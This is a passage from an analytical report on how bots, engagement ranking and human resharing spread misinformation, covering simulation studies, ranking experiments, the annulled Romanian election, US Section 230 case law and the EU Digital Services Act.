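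Real people also send the ranking system strategic signals. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some do this to help authors whose work they think the platform suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, such a campaign improves recommendations for a minority whose tastes the system had failed to learn. A detector that looks only for coordinated engagement would have trouble distinguishing these users from an influence campaign.

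### Measuring how far pushed content gets

Researchers cannot ethically release a bot network on a live platform, so they simulate one. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulate 200 agents, most of them standing in for ordinary users, and 1,000 items such as films or news stories. Coordinated accounts try to push 40 of those items. In each of 30 rounds, the coordinated accounts interact with the pushed items, the recommender updates, each ordinary user gets a list of ten items, and the user's simulated clicks, likes, comments and shares go back into the recommender.

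Each run with an attack is paired with a run without one that starts from the same random numbers and has the same users and items, including the 40 targets. The main result is the lift, which is the difference between the two runs in the targets' share of ordinary users' recommendation slots. If the targets fill 4% of the slots without an attack and 20% with one, the lift is 0.16. The design therefore measures a removal effect directly, which studies of real platforms have rarely done for bots.

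The simulated users' histories came from three public datasets. The table gives the average lift over ten pairs of runs when one operator directed all the coordinated accounts at the same targets within short periods.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, taste and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
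| Music (LastFM) | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

The attack had no effect under random ranking, because the recommender ignored the bots' engagement. Under popularity ranking on the music data, the attack gave pushed items nearly five more of every ten slots. If 150 of the 200 agents were ordinary users, they had 45,000 slots between them, so each of the operator's 1,120 fake interactions produced about 19 extra appearances. Li and colleagues suggest that music is vulnerable because people listen to the same artists repeatedly, which gives popularity time to build, but they did not test this.

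Another test used LightGCN, a trained recommender that represents users and items as a network and suggests items close to each user. The attackers added fake profiles that interacted with one target film and 20 popular ones, which linked the target to real people's tastes. The lift was essentially zero up to 15% injected profiles and at most 0.002 at 20%. At 25%, it was about 0.035 for obscure, moderately popular and popular targets, and it was positive in all 45 combinations of target and random start. Fake profiles that interacted only with the target produced almost no lift at any level.

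The lifts of 0.035 and 0.470 can't be compared directly because they have different maximums. A single film can fill at most one slot in a list of ten, a lift of 0.1, whereas 40 pushed items could fill the whole list. If the lists in this test also had ten slots, a lift of 0.035 means the target appeared in roughly a third of them.

A smaller experiment with the same recommender shows why an attack could go unnoticed. With 5% fake profiles, the target rose more than 1,200 places in the rankings without entering anyone's top 20. With 20%, it was in the top 20 for 97% of users. The recommender's accuracy on real users' held-out choices did not change (recall stayed at 0.070), so an engineer monitoring only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

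Li and colleagues then tried defences. Lowering the scores of items with suspiciously synchronised engagement reduced the lift in all six settings they tested. Penalising near-duplicate content or adding variety to the lists often did nothing or made matters worse, because neither affects the signal the attackers were exploiting. But the synchronisation penalty relied on perfect information about timing, which no platform has, and it could also penalise fans or people responding to an emergency, who often act at the same time.

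### Why the figures do not transfer to a live platform

The attackers' budget was large relative to the audience. They had 1,120 fake interactions for 200 agents, or 5.6 per agent, and matching that ratio on a platform with ten million users would take 56 million. When Li and colleagues raised the number of users to 1,000 and kept the budget fixed, the lift on the music data fell. Real operators can also concentrate on one community, so neither the 25% figure nor the budget per user reliably indicates what an attack would need.

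The simulated users do not pass items to one another, so the simulator has no cascades. The catalogue is fixed, whereas a social media feed replaces most of its posts within a day or two. The simulated platform also does not delete fake accounts unless the researchers add a defence. Finally, the simulator cannot separate the effect of coordination from the effect of the number of fake interactions. Bots in the comparison condition acted at random times and made only 552 fake interactions, so the coordinated accounts did better partly because they made more of them.

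Li and colleagues chose the formula that determines how the simulated users behave. When they fitted a click model to real news data, the lift rose from 0.085 to 0.102, but the model was only slightly better than chance at telling clicked stories from ignored ones (an AUC of 0.59). When a language model scored some of the users' choices, the lift was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero, but that run lasted three rounds instead of thirty, which gave the feedback loop little time to build. The sounder conclusion is that fake engagement spreads content when it matches a signal that the ranking rewards, and that how far the content spreads depends on the platform.

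### Influence without contact

In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated 100 agents, with opinions from 0 to 1, to test whether a bot could change the opinions of people who rarely encounter it. A recommender learned from everyone's behaviour which opinions each agent was likely to engage with, and agents who engaged with an opinion adjusted their own. A second version was identical, including its random numbers, except that it added a bot with a fixed opinion. Across 100 repetitions, adding the bot moved the average opinion and made virtually every agent more extreme, including those that never interacted with it directly.

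Bots can affect what people see through the recommender's training data. Suppose 99 people each engage with 10% of the extreme posts they see, and a bot engages with all the extreme posts it sees. If all 100 accounts supply the same amount of data, the overall engagement rate with extreme posts is 10.9%. If the bot is ten times as active as a person, the rate is 18.3%. A recommender that learned from those averages would show extreme posts to everybody more often, but a map of who reposted whom would not show the bot's role in the increase.

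Pescetelli and colleagues describe their simulation as a proof of concept. They programmed the agents to prefer extreme opinions, which increases the bot's effect. The single bot also made up 1% of the network, equivalent to a million accounts on a platform with 100 million users. Still, the simulation shows one way bots could matter more than the studies of retweet networks suggest.

Bots also do damage in other simulations that leave out ranking. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) gave each simulated account a short feed of recent posts from the accounts it followed. Accounts either posted something new or reposted something that looked good. The bots' posts had no quality but looked at least as good as other people's. The average quality of what people saw fell sharply once they followed about 1% or more of the bots, and beyond that point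 it hardly mattered how appealing the bots' posts were. When people followed few bots, targeting accounts with many followers added little harm. When they followed more, targeting reduced the harm, because the junk accumulated in the feeds of a few popular accounts and left other people's feeds cleaner.

*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to a network taken from real data. It compared infiltration (getting real users to follow fake accounts), deception (posting material that users are likely to reshare) and flooding (posting in large volumes). Infiltration again did the most damage, and influential accounts made communities more vulnerable.

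Lou and colleagues argue that their model is realistic because it reproduces patterns from real platforms. With a few unappealing bots, good and bad items become equally viral, as some studies found. With more bots, or more appealing ones, bad items spread further, as Vosoughi and colleagues found for false news on Twitter. But since the model can be made to match either finding by changing two settings, these matches show only that bots could produce the patterns. On Twitter, false news still spread further than true news when suspected bots were excluded, which suggests that people caused the difference.

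### When reactions train the ranking

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, without bots, on how human reactions and ranking affect each other. The experiment showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it. Those choices changed the order that the next participant saw.

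Under the neutral rule, every click added one point to an article's popularity, and everybody saw the same ranking. Under the engagement rule, a like or share added another 100 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants each saw a ranking based only on their own group's choices. Suppose a centrist article gets 20 clicks and 6 likes in the right-leaning group, while a far-right article gets 14 clicks and 7 likes. The neutral rule puts the centrist article ahead, 20 to 14. The engagement rule puts the far-right article ahead, 714 to 620.

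In an earlier round with 432 participants and fixed rankings, people with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. Position also mattered, as an article in first place was an estimated two times as likely to get a click as the same article in tenth. If rankings respond to reactions, the most partisan people could therefore determine what moderate people on their side see first.

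Under the engagement rule, participants' clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20%, mostly in place of clicks on centrist articles. For right-leaning participants, far-right articles moved from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly.

The experiment ran 24 separate rankings, three for each combination of topic and rule. Because clicks within one ranking influence one another, each combination gave only three independent results, and a test that compared whole rankings could not reach statistical significance. The difference did hold up when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. They tested personalisation and the reward for likes together, not separately. In their simulations each had a separate effect, and personalisation had the larger effect on how far apart left and right were. The simulations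 had also predicted the differences between topics and rules well (a correlation of 0.88). Most of the simulations described here have not been checked against human behaviour in this way.

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read, not what they believed, and told them to choose something. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, reaches a similar conclusion about false content using a theoretical model of the same loop. In that model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies both misinformation and polarisation.

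### Do people need the ranking system?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue that the problems may have deeper causes than ranking. They created 500 users run by a language model, with ages, incomes, religions and politics drawn from a survey of American voters. The users could write posts about news headlines, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, they had sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within the same political group (a score of −0.84 on a standard index). A tenth of the users had 75% to 80% of the followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than other users (a correlation of 0.11).

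Half of each user's timeline was strangers' posts, and the simulation favoured those with many reposts, although Larooij and Törnberg describe these results as arising without recommendation algorithms. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test of that claim.

| Outcome | Popular posts favoured | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by party | −0.84 | no improvement |
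| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Link between partisanship and influence | weak | stronger |

In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the concentration of attention but not the sorting by party. Removing it also made strong partisans relatively more influential. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the sorting to reposts, which introduce users to new accounts. If people repost what fits their politics, their followers see more accounts that share those politics and follow them. The ranking system that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested would then strengthen a tendency that exists without it.

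The weight this simulation deserves depends on whether language models behave like people on social media. A model trained on a lot of text about partisan Americans may reproduce the stereotype when a prompt gives it a party. Hiding users' biographies from one another changed the results little, and two other language models produced the same general pattern, but models trained on similar text could share the same bias. Larooij and Törnberg call the simulated users black boxes, say that such simulations are harder to check against data than conventional ones, and present their findings as a starting point. The users' party allegiances also came from the survey, so the simulation is evidence about whom people follow, not about whether social media changes their views.

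The case for such simulations is that they can screen ideas before anyone tries them on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, exposed 13,835 simulated users run by language models to real posts from X and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The researchers compared the simulated effect of another method, adding more news to the feed, with an experiment on people and found that the two effects had the same direction and similar efficiency. They report no such comparison for moving news up the feed, so their leading recommendation depends on the simulation alone.

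### Creators who learn what travels

In all of these studies of ranking, the researchers supplied the content or programmed how users would produce it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this leaves out an important effect. People who post learn from ranking which posts spread, and this gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. If he is right, an experiment could find that a ranked feed barely changes its readers' beliefs even while ranking makes the whole platform's content worse.

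Suppose a creator publishes ten calm posts and ten provocative ones each month, and the ranking gives each calm post 1,000 views and each provocative one 3,000. The creator gets 40,000 views. Switching to five calm posts and fifteen provocative ones would bring 50,000. Followers with chronological feeds would then see the extra provocative posts too, and a study that attributed posts to their authors would attribute all of them to the creator. The mix of posts can also become more provocative without any creator learning which posts get more views, if calm creators lose interest and provocative ones stay.

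Some evidence suggests that the incentive exists. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of Japanese posts on X, found that ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger to gain engagement) tended to spread faster than other posts and drew angrier replies. Li and Gao cite research that found misinformation sources on Facebook got disproportionately high engagement for their number of followers. Neither result shows that creators changed what they posted in response.

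The evidence on whether rewards change behaviour is mixed. Ceylan and colleagues found that giving people points for sharing false headlines led them to share more of them later in the same online session. Oda and colleagues found that awards did not make Reddit users' later posts measurably more logical, emotional or moral, but each group had only 50 to 68 people. Creators who check their view counts every day also get far more feedback than a single award provides.

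Experiments that change only some readers' feeds would miss the effect of ranking on what creators post. Suppose provocative posts would make up 20% of what people saw on a platform that had never ranked posts by engagement. Creators' adaptation to ranking adds 10 percentage points for everyone, and the ranked feed adds 10 more for those who use it. Provocative posts would then make up 40% of ranked feeds and 30% of chronological ones. Comparing the two would give an effect of 10 points, but the full effect of ranking on people with ranked feeds is 20 points.

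Randomising whole communities would reduce spillover between readers and put creators and their audiences under the same rule. A platform could choose, say, 100 forums or language areas that have little contact with one another, give half of them engagement-based ranking and half a chronological feed, and wait at least a year. The researchers would need to assess everything people wrote, including posts that hardly anyone saw, because a sample of popular posts would reflect both what people wrote and which posts the ranking promoted. Following the same people throughout would separate those who changed their style from those who left or arrived. Switching the rules back at the end would show whether any changes in what people wrote were reversed.

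Randomly assigning individual creators would take fewer resources. The platform could distribute some creators' posts by predicted engagement and others' by a different rule. But creators copy one another and their posts compete for the same slots, so the two groups would affect each other.

A laboratory version would need a modest change to the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, which gave separate groups of people their own evolving rankings. Participants could write the headlines as well as choose among them, and earn money based on how many clicks their headlines attracted. If the headlines became more misleading over successive rounds under the engagement rule but not under the neutral one, Clementson's argument would have its first direct support. If they became similarly more misleading under both rules, the pressure to mislead would more likely come from competing for readers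 than from the ranking rule.

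## Who is answerable for the spread, in ethics and in law?

Measuring how much each cause contributed to the spread does not settle who is to blame for it. In the worked example with three causes, removing ranking reduces the spread by the same amount whether the engineers had ignored ten warnings or received none, and whether the people who reshared the post were lying or believed it.

### What blame depends on

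Blame usually depends on what a person knew, what they could control, whether they could have foreseen the harm and whether they had a duty to prevent it. Someone who reposts a false name after the police have corrected it deserves more blame than someone who reposted it before the correction, even if both added the same number of views. A junior engineer and a chief executive may both know that a ranking rule spreads rumours, but only the chief executive can order a change. Someone who happens to notice a rumour usually has no duty to stop it, while a company that sells advertising beside it may have one. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for what an agent believed, but not for duty.

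Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive at Meta, held individual users, not platforms, responsible for spreading misinformation, according to WRAL TechWire's *Misinformation blame game* (2021). *As tech giants and algorithms distort the information landscape*, an essay on the duty to be informed, calls that sort of view mistaken. It starts from what philosophers call the epistemic condition, roughly that people are responsible only for what they knew, or should have known, they were doing.

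Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, argues that most people cannot reasonably be expected to use any method that would largely protect their beliefs from misinformation on social media. Declining to share a rumour is easier, even for someone who can't tell whether it is true, so Millar's argument excuses believing a rumour more than it excuses passing it on.

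### Does a user's decision to share break the chain?

Bosworth's position resembles an old legal idea. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that when people trace a harm back, they normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. If a driver leaves a car unlocked and a thief takes it and runs somebody over, the thief caused the injury and the driver only provided the opportunity. Lawyers call the thief's conduct an intervening act. The injury would not have happened without both the unlocked car and the theft, so the but-for test cannot explain why people stop at the thief.

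The rule has exceptions. If a shopkeeper sells poison labelled as sugar and a customer bakes it into a cake, the customer acted freely but did not know the facts, so any deaths trace back to the shopkeeper. The chain of causation also holds when someone had a duty to guard against the act that intervened. In an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable.

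Who is answerable for a repost depends on the sharer. A supersharer who knowingly spreads a false story breaks the chain of causation, but a person who believed the story does not, so the harm traces back to whoever made it up. The hardest case is a person who reposts out of habit. If Ceylan and colleagues are right that platforms' rewards instil the habit, such reposts are hardly deliberate, and the platform that designed the rewards stays in the chain. A platform's defence is therefore strongest when its users spread falsehoods knowingly, and nobody has established how many do.

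Platforms also cannot easily claim that they could not foresee reposts, because ranking models such as X's predict them. But a model can predict that 2% of viewers will repost a false name without predicting that some of them will riot.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming everybody equally favours those who did most. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and knew. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She added that people blame the computer, that the industry treats bugs as inevitable, and that companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability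 for it.

Suppose a team at a platform trains a model to predict replies. An analyst finds that weighting replies heavily keeps people on the site, a manager approves the change, and an understaffed safety team never checks how it affects the spread of rumours. Nobody intended to spread a false name, and everyone can truthfully say that the harm also depended on the others.

This makes it hard to blame any one employee, but the company is easier to blame because its staff can easily coordinate, unlike the strangers who repost a rumour. In Friedenberg and Halpern's approach, that ability adds to a group's blame. X has already cut the weight its recommender gives a reply, which shows that it controls that weight.

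A lack of bad intent also protects a company less once it can know about the harm. TikTok's search box kept suggesting the false Southport name for hours after the police had corrected it. Even if nobody at the company wanted this, it could have found out and stopped it in that time.

A drawback of holding the company answerable is that it is also the easiest party to find. Someone who runs fake accounts to spread a rumour deserves more blame, because they intend the result, but they may be anonymous and abroad. If the authorities pursue whoever they can reach, the company may have to answer for that person's part as well as its own.

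### Romania's annulled presidential vote

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent whom polls had placed far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Romanian officials pointed to coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommender, but the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

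Two days before the annulment, Romania's president declassified security service files describing a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. Romania had also sent classified documents to the European Commission. Romania's national news agency, Agerpres, reports in *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said these documents described massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok that bots had amplified.

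Agerpres reports that in April 2025 TikTok listed six covert influence networks targeting Romanian audiences that it had removed in 2024, though these networks did not necessarily support Georgescu. But TikTok told the Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign, according to documents that the US House Judiciary Committee published in 2026. The size of the network and who ran it remain in dispute.

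The evidence of payment is firmer. According to the declassified files, one TikTok user paid about $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. The files also described a campaign in which influencers talked about the qualities of an ideal president. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, then reported that the tax authority had traced the money for that campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. If Snoop was right, officials had presented a campaign that began as a rival party's marketing as one of the signs of a hostile operation.

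The claims about the recommender are the hardest to check. According to the files, TikTok had not labelled Georgescu's videos as a candidate's, and this let them reach far more people than his rivals' videos did. TikTok denied favouring him. Outsiders cannot tell how many of his views came from recommendations, or how many of those recommendations resulted from fake or paid engagement that TikTok's system counted as interest.

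The Constitutional Court ruled on the fairness of the process, including undeclared funding and unequal exposure, so it did not need an estimate of the votes gained. That is a reasonable ground for annulling an election, since voters are entitled to a fair procedure whether or not a breach changed the result. But it leaves open whether Georgescu would have won the round anyway. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won.

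The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024. It is examining whether the company managed the risk that coordinated accounts would manipulate its recommender, and how it handled paid political content. The investigation was still open on 8 October 2026. Regnier said that the Commission was demanding a lot of evidence from TikTok, and that other European elections now contribute to the case.

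### How US courts treat recommendation

A Romanian voter who sued TikTok in the United States would probably lose at the outset. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted. It generally protects the platform that ranked a false claim and, because it covers users, the people who reposted it, as California's Supreme Court held in 2006. The original author remains liable, so most of the legal responsibility falls on someone whom the split between bots, ranking and sharers leaves out.

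In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had knowingly aided the group, partly by recommending its content. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, reasoning that their algorithms matched content of any kind with users likely to view it and that the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. The Court did not decide the scope of Section 230.

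In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content, did not bar claims over TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child who died attempting the challenge. Shortly before, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had described choosing and arranging other people's posts as expression. The appeals court concluded that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech.

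Other courts have refused to follow that ruling. *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) concerned a white supremacist who killed nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. In that case, another federal appeals court compared Facebook's algorithm to newspaper editors deciding what goes on the front page, and held that Section 230 protected Meta.

A New York appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, applied the same reasoning in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) to the 2022 shooting in Buffalo, in which a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket. Survivors and families argued that addictive, defectively designed platforms had helped to radicalise him. The court said the platforms were protected either way, because a recommendation is either someone else's content, for which Section 230 shields them from liability, or their own speech, which the First Amendment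 protects.

The majority wrote that the families could not plausibly claim that the gunman would have killed anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. That shows the racist content was necessary for the killings, but the design was also necessary if the gunman would never have seen so much of that content without the recommendations. The dissenting judges argued that notifications through the night, endless scrolling and weak parental controls were design choices for which the companies could be held responsible without anyone judging the posts.

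The First Amendment argument also conflicts with the claim that ranking only passes on what users want. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court did not consider feeds that respond solely to how users behave, so a company that describes its ranking that way may weaken its claim that the ranking is its own expression. The Appellate Division avoided the problem because the families had accused the companies of choosing material to maximise engagement. But the two kinds of ranking differ little, since predicting engagement depends largely on how users behave.

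On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court upheld the dismissal four to three, as Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the court relied on causation, not Section 230. The majority found the gunman's conduct so extraordinary that it severed the causal chain, making it an intervening act in Hart and Honoré's sense. The majority opinion runs to six paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to cases where the alleged addiction harmed the killer and not the plaintiffs directly (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

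Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, accepted that the families had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. But she did not think the killings were a reasonably foreseeable result, and stressed how carefully the gunman had planned them. She also worried about how far liability would reach if a correlation between social media use and some users' crimes were enough. That worry is more about the consequences of a rule than about what caused the deaths, which supports a common criticism of the doctrine, that judges use "the chain" to express policy decisions. The three dissenters thought the case should continue. Peltz reports that they cited the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict".

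If a rumour leads to a riot, the people injured are in much the same legal position as the Buffalo families, because the rioters chose to attack. The platform would have a weaker causation argument if the harm came from the reposting itself, as when thousands of people repeat a false accusation against a named person. Reposting is predictable, so a court could hardly call it extraordinary. Section 230 would then probably decide the case.

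Federal courts still apply Section 230 broadly. On 28 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states declined to revive *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, in which Rohingya plaintiffs from Myanmar alleged that Facebook's design had encouraged the hatred that led to violence against them. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, the court reasoned that their complaint came down to Facebook promoting posts because people engaged with them, which counts as publishing. The judges also signalled concern about how far the law reaches, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026). In June, two of the plaintiffs were seeking a rehearing by the full court, which Meta opposed, according to Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026).

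Plaintiffs have done better when they claim that a platform harmed its own users, because no third person's crime comes between the platform and the harm. In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). In August, the court that had ruled for Meta in the Rohingya case refused to hear Meta's early appeal in a group of addiction cases, saying that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta also asked the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that had let similar claims proceed (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

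The Knight Institute proposes a middle course in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a summary of its brief to New York's highest court. Platforms would keep their immunity for recommending posts unless they materially contributed to the illegality beyond amplifying speech. They could still be liable for design decisions separable from publishing. Under that test, a platform that only showed a false post to more people would be immune, however large its causal share.

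### The European duty to manage risk

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can penalise a large platform for failing to address risks, without proving its share of a harm or waiting for harm to occur. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections and public security. They must consider how their recommenders affect those risks and how other people might exploit the service with fake or automated accounts, then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks.

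On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Act because of a "rabbit hole" effect, in which watching one type of video brings more of the same. The findings cover how TikTok assessed the risk and what it did about it, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. In February the Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding about infinite scrolling, which TikTok called "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Both findings concern users' wellbeing, not false posts or elections. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

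This approach suits a problem in which the platform holds most of the evidence and feed experiments on a few users can miss effects on everyone. Causation still matters, because a measure reduces a risk only if the thing it changes contributes to the harm. The Commission therefore needs some reason to think that a different recommender would have made manipulation harder in Romania. A fine on the platform also compensates nobody and does not penalize whoever ran the fake accounts.

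Broad duties also give the regulator considerable discretion, which is awkward when the risk concerns an election. According to Agerpres, Regnier said that the Commission does not care who wins, only that the result reflects the citizens' choice, but added that it would of course prefer a "European" party. Critics who suspect that political preferences influence enforcement could cite the second remark as evidence.

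### Whom the public blames

*People Expect Joint Accountability for Online Misinformation* (Lima, Han and Cha, 2021) reports a survey of 496 people on who is responsible for creating false information, spreading it and failing to prevent it. The answers differed across the three, so a survey that asked only who is to blame for misinformation would mix separate judgements.

People may also misjudge their own part in the spread. In an open-ended study of 99 people for *Others Are to Blame* (2022), the same researchers found that participants tended to place responsibility outside themselves. If that tendency is common, surveys will understate the blame that belongs to ordinary sharers, because those sharers are the ones answering. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026), a psychology paper, concludes that blame "traces the causal chain of actions". People who reason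 that way may overlook a ranking rule, because nobody visibly acts each time it puts a post in a feed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2024), in *Blame and obligation*, asked Americans whom they blame for disinformation and, separately, who is obliged to stop it. Libertarian views affected the answers in ways that left–right politics did not capture. A person can consistently blame a rumour's author and still expect the platform to limit it. Similarly, the Digital Services Act requires TikTok to manage risks from videos it did not make.

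## Which AI components should alignment work try to change?

Alignment work tries to make AI systems do what people want. On social media, it could change the ranking system, the language models that write posts and run accounts, the software that detects those accounts, or the AI tools that users run on their own feeds. The choice should depend on how much a feasible change to each component would reduce the spread, which can differ greatly from that component's share of the blame.

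### Share of the blame and the effect of a fix

In the worked example with three causes, bots have the smallest Shapley share of the added exposures (19%) and human resharing has the largest (49%). Suppose a platform can delete every bot but can cut the effect of reshares by only a tenth. If reducing a cause's effect prevents exposures in proportion, deleting the bots prevents 40,000 exposures and discouraging reshares prevents 7,500, so bots are the better target despite having the smallest share.

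| Change | Exposures prevented (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Delete all the bots | 40 |
| Switch ranking off | 60 |
| Cut the effect of ranking by a tenth | 6 |
| Cut the effect of human resharing by a tenth | 7.5 |
| Delete all the bots and switch ranking off | 70 |

The effect of a partial fix may not be proportional to its size. If a post needs a certain score before strangers see it, a small cut in scores could keep strangers from seeing one post but make no difference to another that is far above the threshold.

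The effects of separate fixes can't be added together either. Switching ranking off prevents 60,000 exposures while the bots are active, but only 30,000 once they have been deleted. Similarly, deleting the bots prevents 40,000 exposures with ranking on, but only 10,000 with it off, so 30,000 of the exposures that depend on bots also depend on ranking. If that is because the ranking system counts fake engagement as real interest, training it to ignore fake engagement could prevent up to 30,000 exposures without deleting any accounts.

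### Changing what the feed rewards

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rank posts by the user's own values instead of by engagement. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the user decides how much each one counts. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and tradition a weight of −1, a post that scores 3 for caring and 1 for tradition gets 5. Participants could tell a feed ranked by a single value from X's usual feed. The platform does not have to decide which values are good, but neither this method nor ranking by stated preferences, as in Milli and colleagues' third feed, checks whether a post is true.

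Platforms could also promote posts that people on opposing sides both value, known as bridging, or push down posts that express partisan hostility. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the effect of hostile posts on 1,256 X users. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence.

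For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feeds of one randomly chosen group, which saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, the extension added flagged posts, and participants cooled by 2.5 degrees. Because opposite changes had opposite effects, the posts are more likely to have been the cause. Neither change significantly affected how much people liked or reshared posts or used X, though the study could have missed slight changes. The study included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, about three-quarters of those screened, so the effect could be smaller across X as a whole. It measured attitudes the day after the experiment, so the effect might not last.

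Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people using desktop computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to a control group or one of five new rankers:

- one promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
- one did the same but also pushed down insults and moral outrage;
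- one replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- one recommended posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties;
- one added news from 95 credible outlets.

On average, the five rankers narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. Part of that came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose less than in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The main index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the range past about 1% of other people.

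Only the ranker that added news (0.044) and the one that promoted constructive posts and pushed down outrage (0.042) had significant effects on their own. Ranking for approval from both parties, the purest form of bridging, had no significant effect. Chance could have produced the average fall in polarisation, because Stray and colleagues chose ten outcomes in advance and report this fall as significant at the 5% level. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and the average is close to the results of similar experiments.

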